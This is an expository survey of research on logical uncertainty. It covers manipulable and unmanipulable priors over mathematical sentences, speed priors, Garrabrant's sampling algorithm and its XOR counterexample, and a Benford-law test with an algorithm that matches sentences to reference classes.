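Once Demski's full prior includes the axioms, proofs can't change it, because every theorem already has probability one. A computable learner must leave some theorems uncertain, and a prover can exploit this by choosing what to reveal. The simplest proof of this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* is mostly Garrabrant's and applies to any computable assignment of probabilities that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability zero.

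Suppose the prover tries to lower the probability of a sentence x that is uncertain for the learner. Some theorem t must have P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, which would separate the two sets.

The prover now proves "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, but the prover doesn't reveal t itself. The learner drops the possibility that x is true and t is false, which held at least half of x's weight. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. For example, if P(x) = 0.5 and P(t | x) = 0.4, the weight of x falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while the weight of "not x" stays at 0.5. The new probability of x is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

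After ten such proofs, even odds have fallen to at most 1 in 1,024. To raise the probability of x, the prover lowers the probability of "not x" in the same way. Real mathematicians can react similarly. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

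The method also works on sentences that the prover will later prove or refute, so the learner can be almost certain of something false until the refutation arrives. This is a problem even if beliefs about independent sentences don't matter much. Demski also worried that mathematicians could mislead themselves by choosing an unfortunate order of proofs. One reply is that the learner should account for why it is seeing these theorems, just as a person should be suspicious if someone picks which coloured balls to show them. Demski had not found a good way to model this.

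*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists manipulation. It uses Demski's process with two changes. First, the process discards a sentence only if a truth table shows the contradiction. This check always finishes, so a program can calculate the prior to any accuracy. Second, the order of the draws represents the order in which the prover announces theorems. When the prover announces φ as the nth theorem, the learner updates on "the nth sentence is φ", not just on φ being true.

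The four-sentence example shows the difference. Suppose the learner starts without the axiom, so that A and B are independent with probability 2/3 each. The cases "A only", "B only" and "neither" have probabilities 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Ordinary conditioning on "A and B are not both true" rescales these and gives A a probability of 2/5. In Eisenstat's method, the learner treats the announcement as the first draw and continues the process from there. A then has probability 4/9, as in the table.

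An undecided sentence φ or its negation could be the next draw, no matter how many implications the prover outputs, so the probability of φ always stays between μ(φ) and 1 − μ(not φ). For example, if μ(φ) is 0.01 and μ(not φ) is 0.005, the probability stays between 0.01 and 0.995.

The probabilities also converge, and the limits depend only on which sentences the prover eventually announces, not on their order. The proof uses a large finite set of sentences that the prover never settles. After enough announcements, the prover has revealed every relation among these sentences that it ever will. From then on, the process almost certainly settles φ through sentences in this set, so new theorems about other sentences hardly change φ's probability.

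The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (Demski, 2018), a hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out that the values of μ add up to one. Fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a μ above 0.01, and for nearly all sentences the bounds allow swings between 1% and 99%. These swings must eventually die out, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty". The learner always treats the next theorem as a random draw, however selective the prover has been so far.

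### Limits and quick guesses

Garrabrant and colleagues object that a coherent limit hardly constrains beliefs at any finite time, and they apply this objection to Demski's prior. Replacing the first 10^100 estimates of Demski's sampling program with arbitrary numbers would leave every limit unchanged.

Even sensible early estimates can be poor. Suppose an approximation to Demski's prior has established only that each huge power of 3 begins with exactly one of the digits 1 to 9. If the nine claims about a power's first digit are equally long, symmetry gives each a probability of 1/9. But about 30% of such powers begin with a 1. Always assigning 1/9 to "this power begins with a 1" gives an average log loss of 1.07 bits per claim, compared with 0.88 bits for the correct frequency and 1 bit for always assigning 1/2. With more time, the approximation will find the first digit of any particular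 power, but there will always be larger powers it has not reached.

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a forum post, Garrabrant asks whether one machine could match frequencies in this way and also converge to a chosen coherent assignment. The two goals do not conflict, because the frequencies concern only sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, while the choice of assignment matters only for independent sentences. But the machine cannot simply use a different method for each kind, because no program can determine which sentences are independent.

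## Solomonoff induction under a time limit, and where it fails

The simplest way to make Solomonoff's method usable is to try only some programs and stop each one after a fixed number of steps. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running this method on 50 years of stock prices. The computer would run out of time before it found a program that reproduced every price, because such programs are extremely rare.

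A program that makes mistakes can become exact if one adds a list of its errors. Suppose a program gets 1% of a million bits wrong. By Manfred's formula, listing the errors in blocks of 1,000 bits takes at most about 103,000 bits. The corrected program is far shorter than a list of all million bits, so it has a large share of the weight in M. But a random search has only about a 2^−103,000 chance of producing the correct list of errors. A learner with a time limit can therefore require exact agreement on only a small number of known answers, and it needs a rule for weighing a program's length against its running time.

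### Length against time

A common rule scores programs on both speed and length, because speed alone would favour a lookup table and shortness alone would favour a very slow proof search. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time has the same effect as adding one bit to the length.

Under this rule, a table of a million answers has a score of about 1,000,020 bits, since printing it takes at least about 2^20 steps. A 1,000-bit proof search that runs for 10^100 steps has a score of about 1,332 bits. The table scores lower only if the search needs more than about 2^999,000 steps. The rule therefore penalises slow programs, but many that no computer could finish still rank ahead of the table.

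### The speed prior

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. A program that prints x in phase i adds 2^−i · 2^−ℓ to the prior probability of x.

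Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this prior has a simpler form, up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant that penalises length less:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

Both sums run over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print it. S_Kt is M with each program's weight divided by its running time. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a weight of 2^−10 in M, 2^−20 in S_Kt and about 2^−30 in S_Fast.

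Two properties justify the name "speed prior". The strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t under S_Kt, and at most a constant times 1/t under S_Fast. Also, if some program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, the share of the weight on programs that take n³ steps or more shrinks to zero as n grows.

The loss bound follows from the same argument as for M. If a program of length ℓ prints the first n bits in t(n) steps, S_Kt gives those bits a probability of at least 2^−ℓ/t(n), so

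total log loss of S_Kt ≤ ℓ + log2 t(n).

For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps, this bound is about 1,040 bits after a million predictions, compared with 1,000 for M. For S_Fast the bound is 2ℓ + log2 t(n) plus a constant, or about 2,040 bits. The slow growth is unavoidable because printing n bits takes at least n steps, so S_Kt gives even the first n bits of 0000… a probability of at most 1/n. Filan and colleagues conclude that either prior makes at most about log n wrong guesses, up to a constant factor, on a sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

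For random sources, only S_Kt has a useful bound. If a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, S_Kt makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more wrong guesses than a predictor that knows the source. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no such guarantee, because a program that imitates a random source must read the random bits as part of its input, and S_Fast counts each of those bits twice. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, S_Kt's total log loss is at most about 811,000 bits plus a small term. The same argument gives S_Fast a bound of 1.62 million bits, which is more than the 1 million bits lost by always answering 1/2.

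This difference matters for logical uncertainty. Suppose bit n takes 2^n steps to compute and, to every faster program, looks like a toss of a coin that gives a 1 one third of the time. One program could calculate all the bits exactly, and another could treat them as tosses of that coin. Their costs on the first n bits follow from the two formulas, ignoring constants and terms that grow like log n:

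| Prior | Exact program | Coin program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S_Kt | n bits | 0.92n bits |
| S_Fast | n bits | 1.84n bits |

Under S_Kt, the coin program eventually outweighs the exact one, as it should if the learner is to stay uncertain about answers it has no time to compute. Under S_Fast, the exact program outweighs the coin program. The margin under S_Kt is small, though, and the exact program would outweigh the coin program there too if bit n took 2^(0.9n) steps instead of 2^n.

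Filan and colleagues approximate S_Fast in exponential time and S_Kt in doubly exponential time, which is far longer than the 2^n steps that would settle bit n directly. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates either prior. By Putnam's diagonal argument, such an approximation would guess every bit of some polynomial-time sequence wrong, but the loss bound allows only about log n mistakes.

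Approximating S_Fast takes only polynomial time along a sequence that a program computes in polynomial time, while approximating S_Kt takes exponential time. Vladimir Vovk had also found a polynomial-time predictor in 1989, but its guarantee covers only sources that stay within limits on time and description length fixed in advance. None of these guarantees covers the theorems unless some polynomial-time source predicts them, and a proof search is not a polynomial-time source.

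### Approximations that may never agree

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of M can't combine their answers to two standard objections. The first objection is that M depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders answer that different versions of M converge as data accumulate. The second is that no program can compute M, and they answer that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these answers conflict because even reasonable approximations need not converge with one another.

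The exact priors converge because each version of M dominates every other. After normalisation, two versions therefore assign probability zero to the same events, and a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that their predictions merge with probability one. However, *Solomonoff Induction* notes that for every pair of versions there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

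Computable priors need not share this agreement about which events have probability zero. By the diagonal argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two distributions can exclude different ones. For example, suppose a prior P′ treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while a prior P puts half its weight on the fair coin and half on the sequence 0000…. After 20 zeros, P gives a probability of about 99.9999% to all later bits being zeros, while P′ still gives this a probability of zero. The disagreement approaches its maximum as the zeros continue, and P gave this outcome a probability of at least 1/2 from the start. Neth cites a general theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if P′ gives probability zero to an event with positive probability under P, then P must also give positive probability to such polarisation.

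If we accepted only approximations that exclude the same sequences, all of them would still rule out some computable patterns in advance, and M was meant to rule out none. Neth disputes the view that M remains the reasoner's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for calculating it, arguing that a physical reasoner can plausibly have only a computable prior.

Neth shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that any serious approximation to M would polarise. The dilemma is also weaker when a time limit determines the right probability. Two learners without enough time to compute a distant digit of π should both give each of its ten possible values a probability of 1/10, whatever universal machines they use. A bounded version of Solomonoff induction could aim for that kind of agreement, as Garrabrant's algorithm of June 2015 did.

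### Garrabrant's algorithm, line by line

Garrabrant described the algorithm, SIA, in the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. Its inputs are an environment E that prints the correct answers in order, a time bound T(N) for the whole algorithm, and a smaller time bound R(N) for the programs it samples.

SIA has to run E, so E must eventually print every answer. An unlimited proof search would run forever on the first independent sentence. The series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* therefore defines bit N as 1 if ZFC proves sentence N with a proof no longer than the Nth Ackermann number, and 0 otherwise. The first two Ackermann numbers are 1 and 4, and the third is an exponential tower of more than 7 trillion 3s. The limit hardly restricts the proofs, but it makes every bit computable in principle.

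| Lines of the code | What SIA does |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Sets n, the number of known answers, to 0 and N, the number of the current question, to 1 |
| 3–4 | Draws a random program M and a random whole number g |
| 5–6 | Starts a loop and checks whether 4^n · R(N) · log R(N) · N is less than T(N) |
| 7–9 | If so, runs E for one more step, and adds 1 to n if E prints another answer |
| 10–13 | After each new answer, draws M and g again until M gives the right answer to all of the first n questions |
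| 14–15 | Outputs M's answer to question N and goes on to the next question |

The random draw in lines 3 and 11 favours short programs more strongly than M does. A program of length ℓ has probability proportional to 2^−3ℓ of being drawn, so each extra bit divides its chance by eight. The programs can also toss coins. SIA outputs a single bit each time, and its probability for a sentence is the chance that this bit is a 1.

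The number g makes the time limit flexible. It equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and the program gets g · R(i) steps for question i. A program that needs ten times the standard limit has only about a one in 500 chance of getting enough time.

Line 6 prevents the search from taking too long. A program that answers every question with a fair coin toss matches n known answers with probability 2^−n, so finding a match takes on average at most a constant times 2^n draws. SIA fetches another answer only when there is enough time for such a search. With R(N) = N² and T(N) = N⁴, it has checked its program against at most 8 answers by question 1,048,576, and fewer if E is slow.

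Garrabrant had a good reason to expect this to work. Suppose a program M answers 1 half the time on a class of claims that are true 30% of the time, such as the claim that a huge power of 3 begins with a 1. Let M′ answer 1 with probability 0.30 on these claims and copy M on everything else. The log loss of M′ is then about 0.12 bits lower per claim. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, SIA penalizes M′ by 300 bits for them, and M′ makes up for this penalty after about 2,550 claims. Its advantage over M then grows without limit.

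A commenter wondered whether a different bad program might win at every stage, so that no single M′ took over. Garrabrant answered by considering a program A that draws a random program and runs it. A can use any of the successive winners, and it can give long programs a much larger chance than SIA does. If the winners kept doing well, A would do better still, and a version of A with the right frequency built in would beat A. This argument is why SIA uses 2^−3ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. Garrabrant claimed that SIA does learn the right frequency if every bit outside the class is 0, although the complete proof was not yet in presentable form.

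The argument for M′ has a gap when the other bits are not trivial. SIA keeps a program only if it gets all the known answers right. M's answers to this class may depend on its answers to other questions, and M′ removes that dependence. M′ can therefore be more accurate than M on the class and still be less likely to be kept.

### The XOR counterexample

In July 2015 Garrabrant published a concrete failure in the same series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. It uses a function f whose value f(n) is a single bit that takes 2^n steps to compute. No faster program can predict it better than a coin that gives a 1 one third of the time. The environment prints

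E(2k) = f(2k),

E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k).

XOR gives a 1 if its two inputs differ and a 0 if they are the same. The sampled programs get about N² steps for question N. (Garrabrant sets T(N) = N³, but with that value the check in line 6 fails for every N above 1 and SIA stops learning. T(N) = N⁴ repairs the example.)

For example, k = 5 links questions 11 and 100,000. The correct answer to question 11 is f(11) XOR f(100,000), and the correct answer to question 100,000 is f(100,000).

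At question 11, a program can run for about 121 steps. Calculating f(11) takes 2,048 steps and calculating f(100,000) takes 2^100,000, so the program can't finish either calculation, and both values look like tosses of a biased coin. They differ with probability 2 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9, which is the right probability for a 1.

At question 100,000, a program has about 10^10 steps, which is enough to calculate f(11) easily but not f(100,000). The value of f(11) gives no information about f(100,000), so the right probability for a 1 is 1/3. SIA can't look up the correct answer to question 11 either, because E needs about 2^100,000 steps to print it and SIA has run E for at most 100,000 steps.

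Compare two programs. Both answer question 11 with a 1 with probability 4/9. At question 100,000, the independent program ignores its earlier answer and gives a 1 with probability 1/3. The copying program calculates f(11), then repeats its earlier answer if f(11) is 0 and reverses it if f(11) is 1. SIA will eventually test both answers, and a program survives only if both are right:

| f(11) | f(100,000) | Correct answers | Independent program survives | Copying program survives |
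| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 5/9 · 2/3 = 10/27 | 5/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, then 1 | 4/9 · 1/3 = 4/27 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 4/9 · 2/3 = 8/27 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 5/9 · 1/3 = 5/27 | 5/9 |

The copying program only has to guess the answer to question 11 correctly, because its answer to question 100,000 must then be right too, whereas the independent program has to guess both. If the copying program gets question 11 wrong, it will be rejected anyway, so the second mistake makes no difference.

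Copying therefore multiplies the chance of survival by 3 when f(100,000) is 1, and by 1.5 when it is 0. In bits, the gain is 1.585 a third of the time and 0.585 two thirds of the time, an average of 0.918 per pair. This average equals the lowest possible expected log loss when predicting a coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3, because the copying program incurs no additional loss on the late answer. After ten typical pairs, the copying program is about 580 times as likely as the independent program to have survived.

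Nearly all the programs that SIA keeps eventually copy in this way. At question 100,000, SIA then answers 1 with probability 4/9 if f(11) is 0 and 5/9 if f(11) is 1. As k grows, its probability for the late bits keeps switching between these two values and never approaches 1/3.

SIA's average log loss on the late answer is 0.955 bits when f(11) is 0 and 1.063 bits when f(11) is 1. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 0.991 bits. Assigning the correct probability of 1/3 would give an average loss of 0.918 bits, and always answering 1/2 would give 1 bit. SIA therefore misses about nine tenths of the improvement over 1/2 that it could get from knowing the frequency.

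The failure depends on when SIA learns the correct answers. If it had learned the answer to question 11 before reaching question 100,000, it would have kept only programs that gave that answer, and copying would have produced the correct value of f(100,000). In the example, SIA must use the program's answer to question 100,000 while its answer to question 11 is still an untested guess, made when the program couldn't calculate f(11). Garrabrant points out that the proper response to learning f(11) would be to revise the earlier answer, but SIA doesn't allow this.

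The failure also takes extremely long to appear, because only one pair ends at each power of ten. If the instructions for copying take 100 bits, SIA penalizes them by 300 bits, and it takes about 327 pairs to offset the penalty. Copying programs would then dominate only after SIA had checked about 10^327 answers. SIA still fails at its purpose, which was to converge to the right probabilities in the limit, but the example is not evidence of how it behaves over any realistic period.

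### Whether SIA fails on theorems

The June post had already tried to show the failure with mathematical sentences. It uses an early claim that a certain huge power begins with a 1, and a late claim that a vastly larger power does. A learner that can't compute the answers should give each claim a probability of about 0.301. It should give 0.301² + 0.699², or 0.579, to a linking sentence, which is true if and only if the two claims are both true or both false. A program should then do well by making its answer to the late claim fit its answer to the linking sentence.

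In the comments, Demski objected that this example might not work if the early claim is one of the questions. A program can then choose its answers to both claims in advance, each "true" with probability 0.301, and answer the linking sentence to fit. Its answer to the linking sentence is then "true" with probability 0.579. When SIA checks the early claim, it eliminates the programs that were wrong about it, and the rest still answer "true" to the late claim with probability 0.301. All three probabilities are correct, even though the answers depend on one another.

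Garrabrant at first suspected that the linking sentences would come out wrong instead, but also suggested removing the early claims from the list of questions, so that a wrong answer to one no longer eliminates a program. Once the program can calculate the true answer to the early claim, it does best to combine that with its earlier answer to the linking sentence. It then outputs "true" for the late claim with probability 0.579 if the early claim is true and 0.421 if it is false. Demski agreed that this version works. (Demski added that these values average to the correct 0.301, but the average is about 0.47.) The XOR example has the same structure, since E never prints f(2k + 1) on its own.

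Demski also described a more general tendency in SIA for programs to store answers in their own text instead of tossing coins for them. SIA penalizes length steeply, so storing a bit incurs a three-bit penalty, whereas matching it by a fair toss incurs a one-bit penalty. But a stored fact can help with many later sentences, so storing it is favored if it saves more than two bits in total on those sentences. The surviving programs would then tend to answer with certainty, and SIA's probabilities would come from the mixture of programs with different stored answers. Demski thought this mixture could still give good probabilities in many cases.

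Neither of them wrote a full proof that SIA fails on the actual list of theorems. Garrabrant acknowledged this in the comments and claimed only that SIA fails on certain selections of sentences that include the test class. The argument for extending the failure to the full list is that nothing in the code depends on which environment it receives. That makes success on the full list unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the other sentences could eliminate the copying programs, as the early claims did in the first example. Garrabrant also conjectured, without proof, that the same failure affects every algorithm that scores programs by how many answers they get right and then samples them by score and complexity.

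### An iterated variant

After conversations with Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, Garrabrant proposed a variant that never uses answers produced under a smaller step limit. To judge sentence n, it starts again from the first sentence and guesses all n answers in order, allowing 2^n steps for each guess.

For each position i, the variant samples random programs until one correctly predicts every known answer from the known answers before it. It then gives this program the guesses made so far in the current run and adds the program's output as guess i. The last guess is the variant's answer for sentence n. During the tests, a program gets 2^(n+j−i) steps to predict known answer j. This is the normal limit of 2^j steps multiplied by 2^(n−i), which is the same for every j, so the program predicts the known answers and the new one under the same conditions.

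This would make copying harmless in the XOR example if the extra time is enough to calculate the early bit but not the late one. The program would guess the answer to question 11 again, this time knowing f(11). It would guess 1 with probability 1/3 if f(11) is 0 and 2/3 if f(11) is 1. XORing that guess with f(11) then gives a 1 at question 100,000 with probability exactly 1/3 in both cases.

The variant's running time is on the order of n · 2^n if the environment is slow enough. Garrabrant had no positive results about it. He suspected that it handles simple cases like this one, but thought it might need a steeper penalty on length or more flexible time limits, as SIA did. A later series, starting with *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, resumed the search for the correct version of Solomonoff induction under limited resources, using learners that output a probability instead of a single guessed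 bit.

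## Matching a sentence to a simple reference class

In August 2015, two months after describing SIA, Garrabrant published an algorithm that provably learns the right frequencies. SIA searches for a program that answers every question, which lets programs do better by linking one answer to another. The new algorithm uses programs only to sort sentences into classes. For each sentence, it searches for a simple class that contains the sentence, calculates the fraction of settled members that are true, and outputs a probability close to that fraction.

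An insurer pricing a policy for a 20-year-old driver with a clean record could use the accident rate for 20-year-olds or the rate for drivers with clean records, and the two rates differ. Philosophers call the choice between such classes the reference class problem. A mathematical sentence also belongs to many classes. Garrabrant and colleagues prefer a class that is defined by a short program and contains no simple subclass with a clearly different frequency of true sentences.

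### The Benford test

The algorithm's test case is a family of enormous powers of 3. In the notation 3↑ⁿk, one arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑¹k = 3^k, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. Formally, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3 and 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)).

| n | 3↑ⁿ3 | First digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 2 |
| 2 | 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987 | 7 |
| 3 | A power tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | Unknown |

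The last ten digits of 3↑³3 are 2464195387. They are easy to find because the final digits of such towers stop changing after a few levels. The first digit is much harder to find. The first digit of 3^k depends on the part of k · log10(3) after the decimal point. It is 1 when that part is below log10(2), or about 0.30103. For k = 27, the product is about 12.88227, and 10^0.88227 is about 7.63, which gives the 7 in the table. For 3↑³3, the exponent k is itself a tower only one level shorter. Calculating the first digit this way would require log10(3) to about as many decimal places as k has digits, which is more than any computer could store.

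Benford's law is the observation that the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow it, because log10(3) is irrational and the fractional parts of its multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* (2017) credits Persi Diaconis with using this connection in 1977 to prove the law for a class of sequences that includes the powers of 2 and the factorials. Someone who has to judge quickly whether 3↑³3, a power of 3, begins with a 1 should therefore give a probability of about 0.301.

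Garrabrant and colleagues turn this into a test. Let s_n be the list position of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A machine that outputs a probability M(N) for sentence N passes the Benford test if M(s_n) converges to log10(2) as n grows. The machine must output M(N) within a constant times R(N) = T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps, where T(N) can be any increasing function that is at least N and at most 3↑^k N for some fixed k. This allows far more time than any real computer has, but 3↑ⁿ3 still outgrows it because k stays fixed as n increases.

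An earlier version of the test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used the Ackermann numbers. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is too, so it always begins with a 1. The test had to make exceptions for these cases, which using powers of 3 avoids.

### What is only conjecture

Nobody has proved that log10(2) is the right answer for these sentences, partly because nobody has proved that about 30.1% of them are true. *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* (2019) includes a theorem about sequences produced by applying one function repeatedly. If such a sequence grows faster than exponentially, it follows Benford's law for almost every starting number, but not all. For example, repeated squaring starting from 10 gives 10, 100, 10,000 and so on, which all begin with 1. The theorem does not cover 3↑ⁿ3, which is one particular sequence and does not come from repeating a single function,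 because the number of arrows changes at each step. Garrabrant and colleagues think the assumption about 30.1% is likely to be true and not very important, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law could replace this one.

The other, more important assumption is that the truth values contain no pattern that a fast program could use to do better than 0.301. The right overall frequency doesn't guarantee this. The leading digits of the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 3, 6, 1, 2, 5 and so on, and *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (2018) describes this sequence as nearly periodic. A power of 2 begins with a 1 exactly when the previous power begins with a 5 or higher, so anyone who knows this rule can predict every answer from the previous leading digit.

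Faster growth removes this kind of pattern. According to *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (2018), the first digits of neighbouring terms of 2^(n²) behave like independent draws from Benford's distribution. The same is true for runs of any fixed length in almost all sequences whose logarithms grow exponentially. This is encouraging for 3↑ⁿ3, but the evidence is only indirect, because a program may easily calculate each first digit even when neighbouring ones are statistically independent, as with 2^(n²).

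### Irreducible patterns

To pass the generalised Benford test, a machine must converge to the right probability on every class of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of one biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a class an irreducible pattern.

The class is an infinite set S of positions in the list of sentences. The axioms must prove or disprove every member, and some program must recognise the members, accepting N within T(N) steps if and only if N is in S. Any program W can then select a subset of S, by accepting some of its members within T(N) steps each. Let r(m, W) be the share of provable sentences among the first m members that W accepts. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if some constant c satisfies

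|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for every program W and every m ≥ 3 for which W accepts at least m members. K(W) is the length of W in bits. With natural logarithms, 3 is the smallest whole number for which log log m is positive.

The factor √m comes from coin tossing. The share of heads in m tosses typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m), or 0.0046 for 10,000 tosses with p = 0.301. Real digit sequences can deviate by about as much as coin tosses do. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* reports that the digit counts among the first billion terms of sequences such as 2^(n²) differ from Benford's prediction by on the order of 10,000. For a billion tosses with the same p, the number of heads typically deviates by about 14,500.

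The factor √(log log m) is there because the bound must hold for every m at once. If someone tosses a coin forever, the share of heads will eventually differ from p by three times the typical deviation, and later by four times. Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1924 that the deviation comes close to √(2p(1 − p)) · √(log log m)/√m infinitely often and that, for any chosen percentage, it eventually stops exceeding this value by more than that percentage. This result is called the law of the iterated logarithm.

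*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes the standard proof, which explains the double logarithm. The proof divides the tosses into stretches that grow geometrically, for example by doubling, so the first m tosses contain about log m stretches. Stretch k can have a failure chance proportional to 1/k², because these chances have a finite sum. The chance of a deviation x times the typical size falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), so x has to grow only like √(log k), which is about √(log log m). This factor grows extremely slowly, from 1.6 for a million members to 2.3 for 10^100.

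*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that a band around the running average cannot shrink faster than √(log log m / m) if it is meant to contain the true mean at every sample size m. The paper also gives an explicit band of this kind. For a coin with p = 0.301 and an approximate error chance of 5%, the band's half-width after 10,000 tosses is about 0.019, compared with 0.009 for a band that has to be right only at that sample size.

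The factor K(W) limits cherry-picking. A program could contain a list of m true members and select only those, which would give a frequency of 1. But such a list takes at least about m bits, and with K(W) = m the bound is c · √(m · log log m), which soon exceeds any possible deviation. The constant c allows for unlikely early runs, such as a coin landing heads on its first 20 flips.

If tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p decided which members of S are provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability one. The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues shows that slightly more than doubling the permitted deviation reduces the chance of exceeding it to at most its square, because the tosses must first stray half the distance and then cover the other half. So if a short program exceeds its limit with chance ε, a program of at least 2^ℓ bits does so with chance at most ε^(2^ℓ).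 Fewer than 4^(2^ℓ) programs have a length between 2^ℓ and 2^(ℓ+1) bits, so the total chance for that group is at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ). With ε = 0.01, the sum over all groups is 0.04 + 0.0016 + …, or about 0.042, and a larger c makes it arbitrarily small.

The definition allows the band to grow faster with K(W) than it needs to for a coin. *Asymptotic Time-Uniform Inference for Parameters in Averaged Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives a similar band for d sequences at once, with an additional log d inside the square root. There are about 2^K programs of K bits, so log d is about 0.69K, and a factor of √K(W) would be enough. In the example with 10,000 tosses, checking 1,024 selections at once widens the band from 0.019 to about 0.026, whereas multiplying by K(W) = 10 would widen it to 0.19. The wider band makes the definition apply to more classes, but it also slows the algorithm down.

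The usual theory of random sequences, which includes Martin-Löf's definition, considers all computable tests. A test with unlimited time could calculate the truth value of every member of S, so no class of provable and disprovable sentences would count as random. The definition therefore limits W to T(N) steps. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that any reasonable definition of time-limited randomness would imply theirs. Yongge Wang's 1996 proof that sequences that pass polynomial-time randomness tests obey the law of the iterated logarithm supports this.

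The definition also removes part of the reference class problem. If a sentence belongs to two irreducible patterns that have infinitely many members in common, the patterns must have the same probability. Suppose instead that their probabilities were 0.3 and 0.5. The program that recognises the second pattern selects the common members from the first, so 30% of them must be true in the long run. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, 50% must be true, which is a contradiction.

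### The algorithm

The algorithm does not receive a list of irreducible patterns. To judge sentence N, it proceeds as follows:

1. List all programs of fewer than log2 N bits that accept N within T(N) steps. Each of them serves both as a class X and as a challenger Y.
2. For each pair X and Y, go through the numbers i from 1 to N that both programs accept within T(i) steps. Run the proof search L on each of these sentences for T(N) steps, and stop at the first one that L does not settle.
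3. Let Q be the number of sentences settled before the stop, and F the share of them that L proved.
4. For each candidate probability P among 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, calculate the score

B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

5. For each P and each Y, take the lowest score that any X achieves. Then take the highest of these results over all Y.
6. Output the P for which that number is lowest.

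The second term of the score, the scaled gap, is the difference between the observed frequency and P, scaled as in the definition of an irreducible pattern. It stays below a constant for the right class and the right P, but for a wrong P it grows like √Q, apart from a slowly growing double-logarithmic factor.

The term K(X) prevents the algorithm from making up a class to fit a particular sentence. A program could accept sentence N together with a million known theorems, and the frequency in that class would suggest P = 1. But the program needs about log N bits to single out an arbitrary N, so its score rises as N grows, while the program for a genuine pattern has a fixed length.

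An example shows why the algorithm also needs challengers. Suppose only two programs accept sentence N. Program A is 8 bits long and describes a broad class in which half of the sentences are true. Program Z is 20 bits long and describes a narrower class, inside A's, in which 30.1% are true. Let Q be 100 million for every pair.

| P | Lowest score against challenger A | Lowest score against challenger Z | Result for P |
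| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.301 | 20, with class Z | 8, with class A | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8, with class A | 58, with either class | 58 |

If A were the only challenger, the algorithm would select P = 0.5, because the broad class has the shorter program. But challenger Z restricts the count to the narrower class, where 0.5 is clearly wrong whichever class X the algorithm chooses. The algorithm therefore selects 0.301.

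The algorithm loops over about N candidates for P, at most N programs for each of X and Y, and N sentences, which makes up to about N⁴ combinations. For each combination, it simulates a program for up to T(N) steps, which takes time proportional to T(N) · log T(N). The total run time is therefore of order T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), which is the limit R(N) in the Benford test. If T(N) = N², judging sentence number 1,000 takes about 2 × 10^19 steps, ignoring constants, or more than 600 years at a billion steps per second. Garrabrant and colleagues offer the algorithm as evidence that the goal is achievable and acknowledge that its run time is impractical.

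### Why the answers converge

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, the algorithm's outputs on the members of S converge to p. Their proof uses two lemmas. Both use the program Z that recognises S, although the algorithm is not given the identity of Z.

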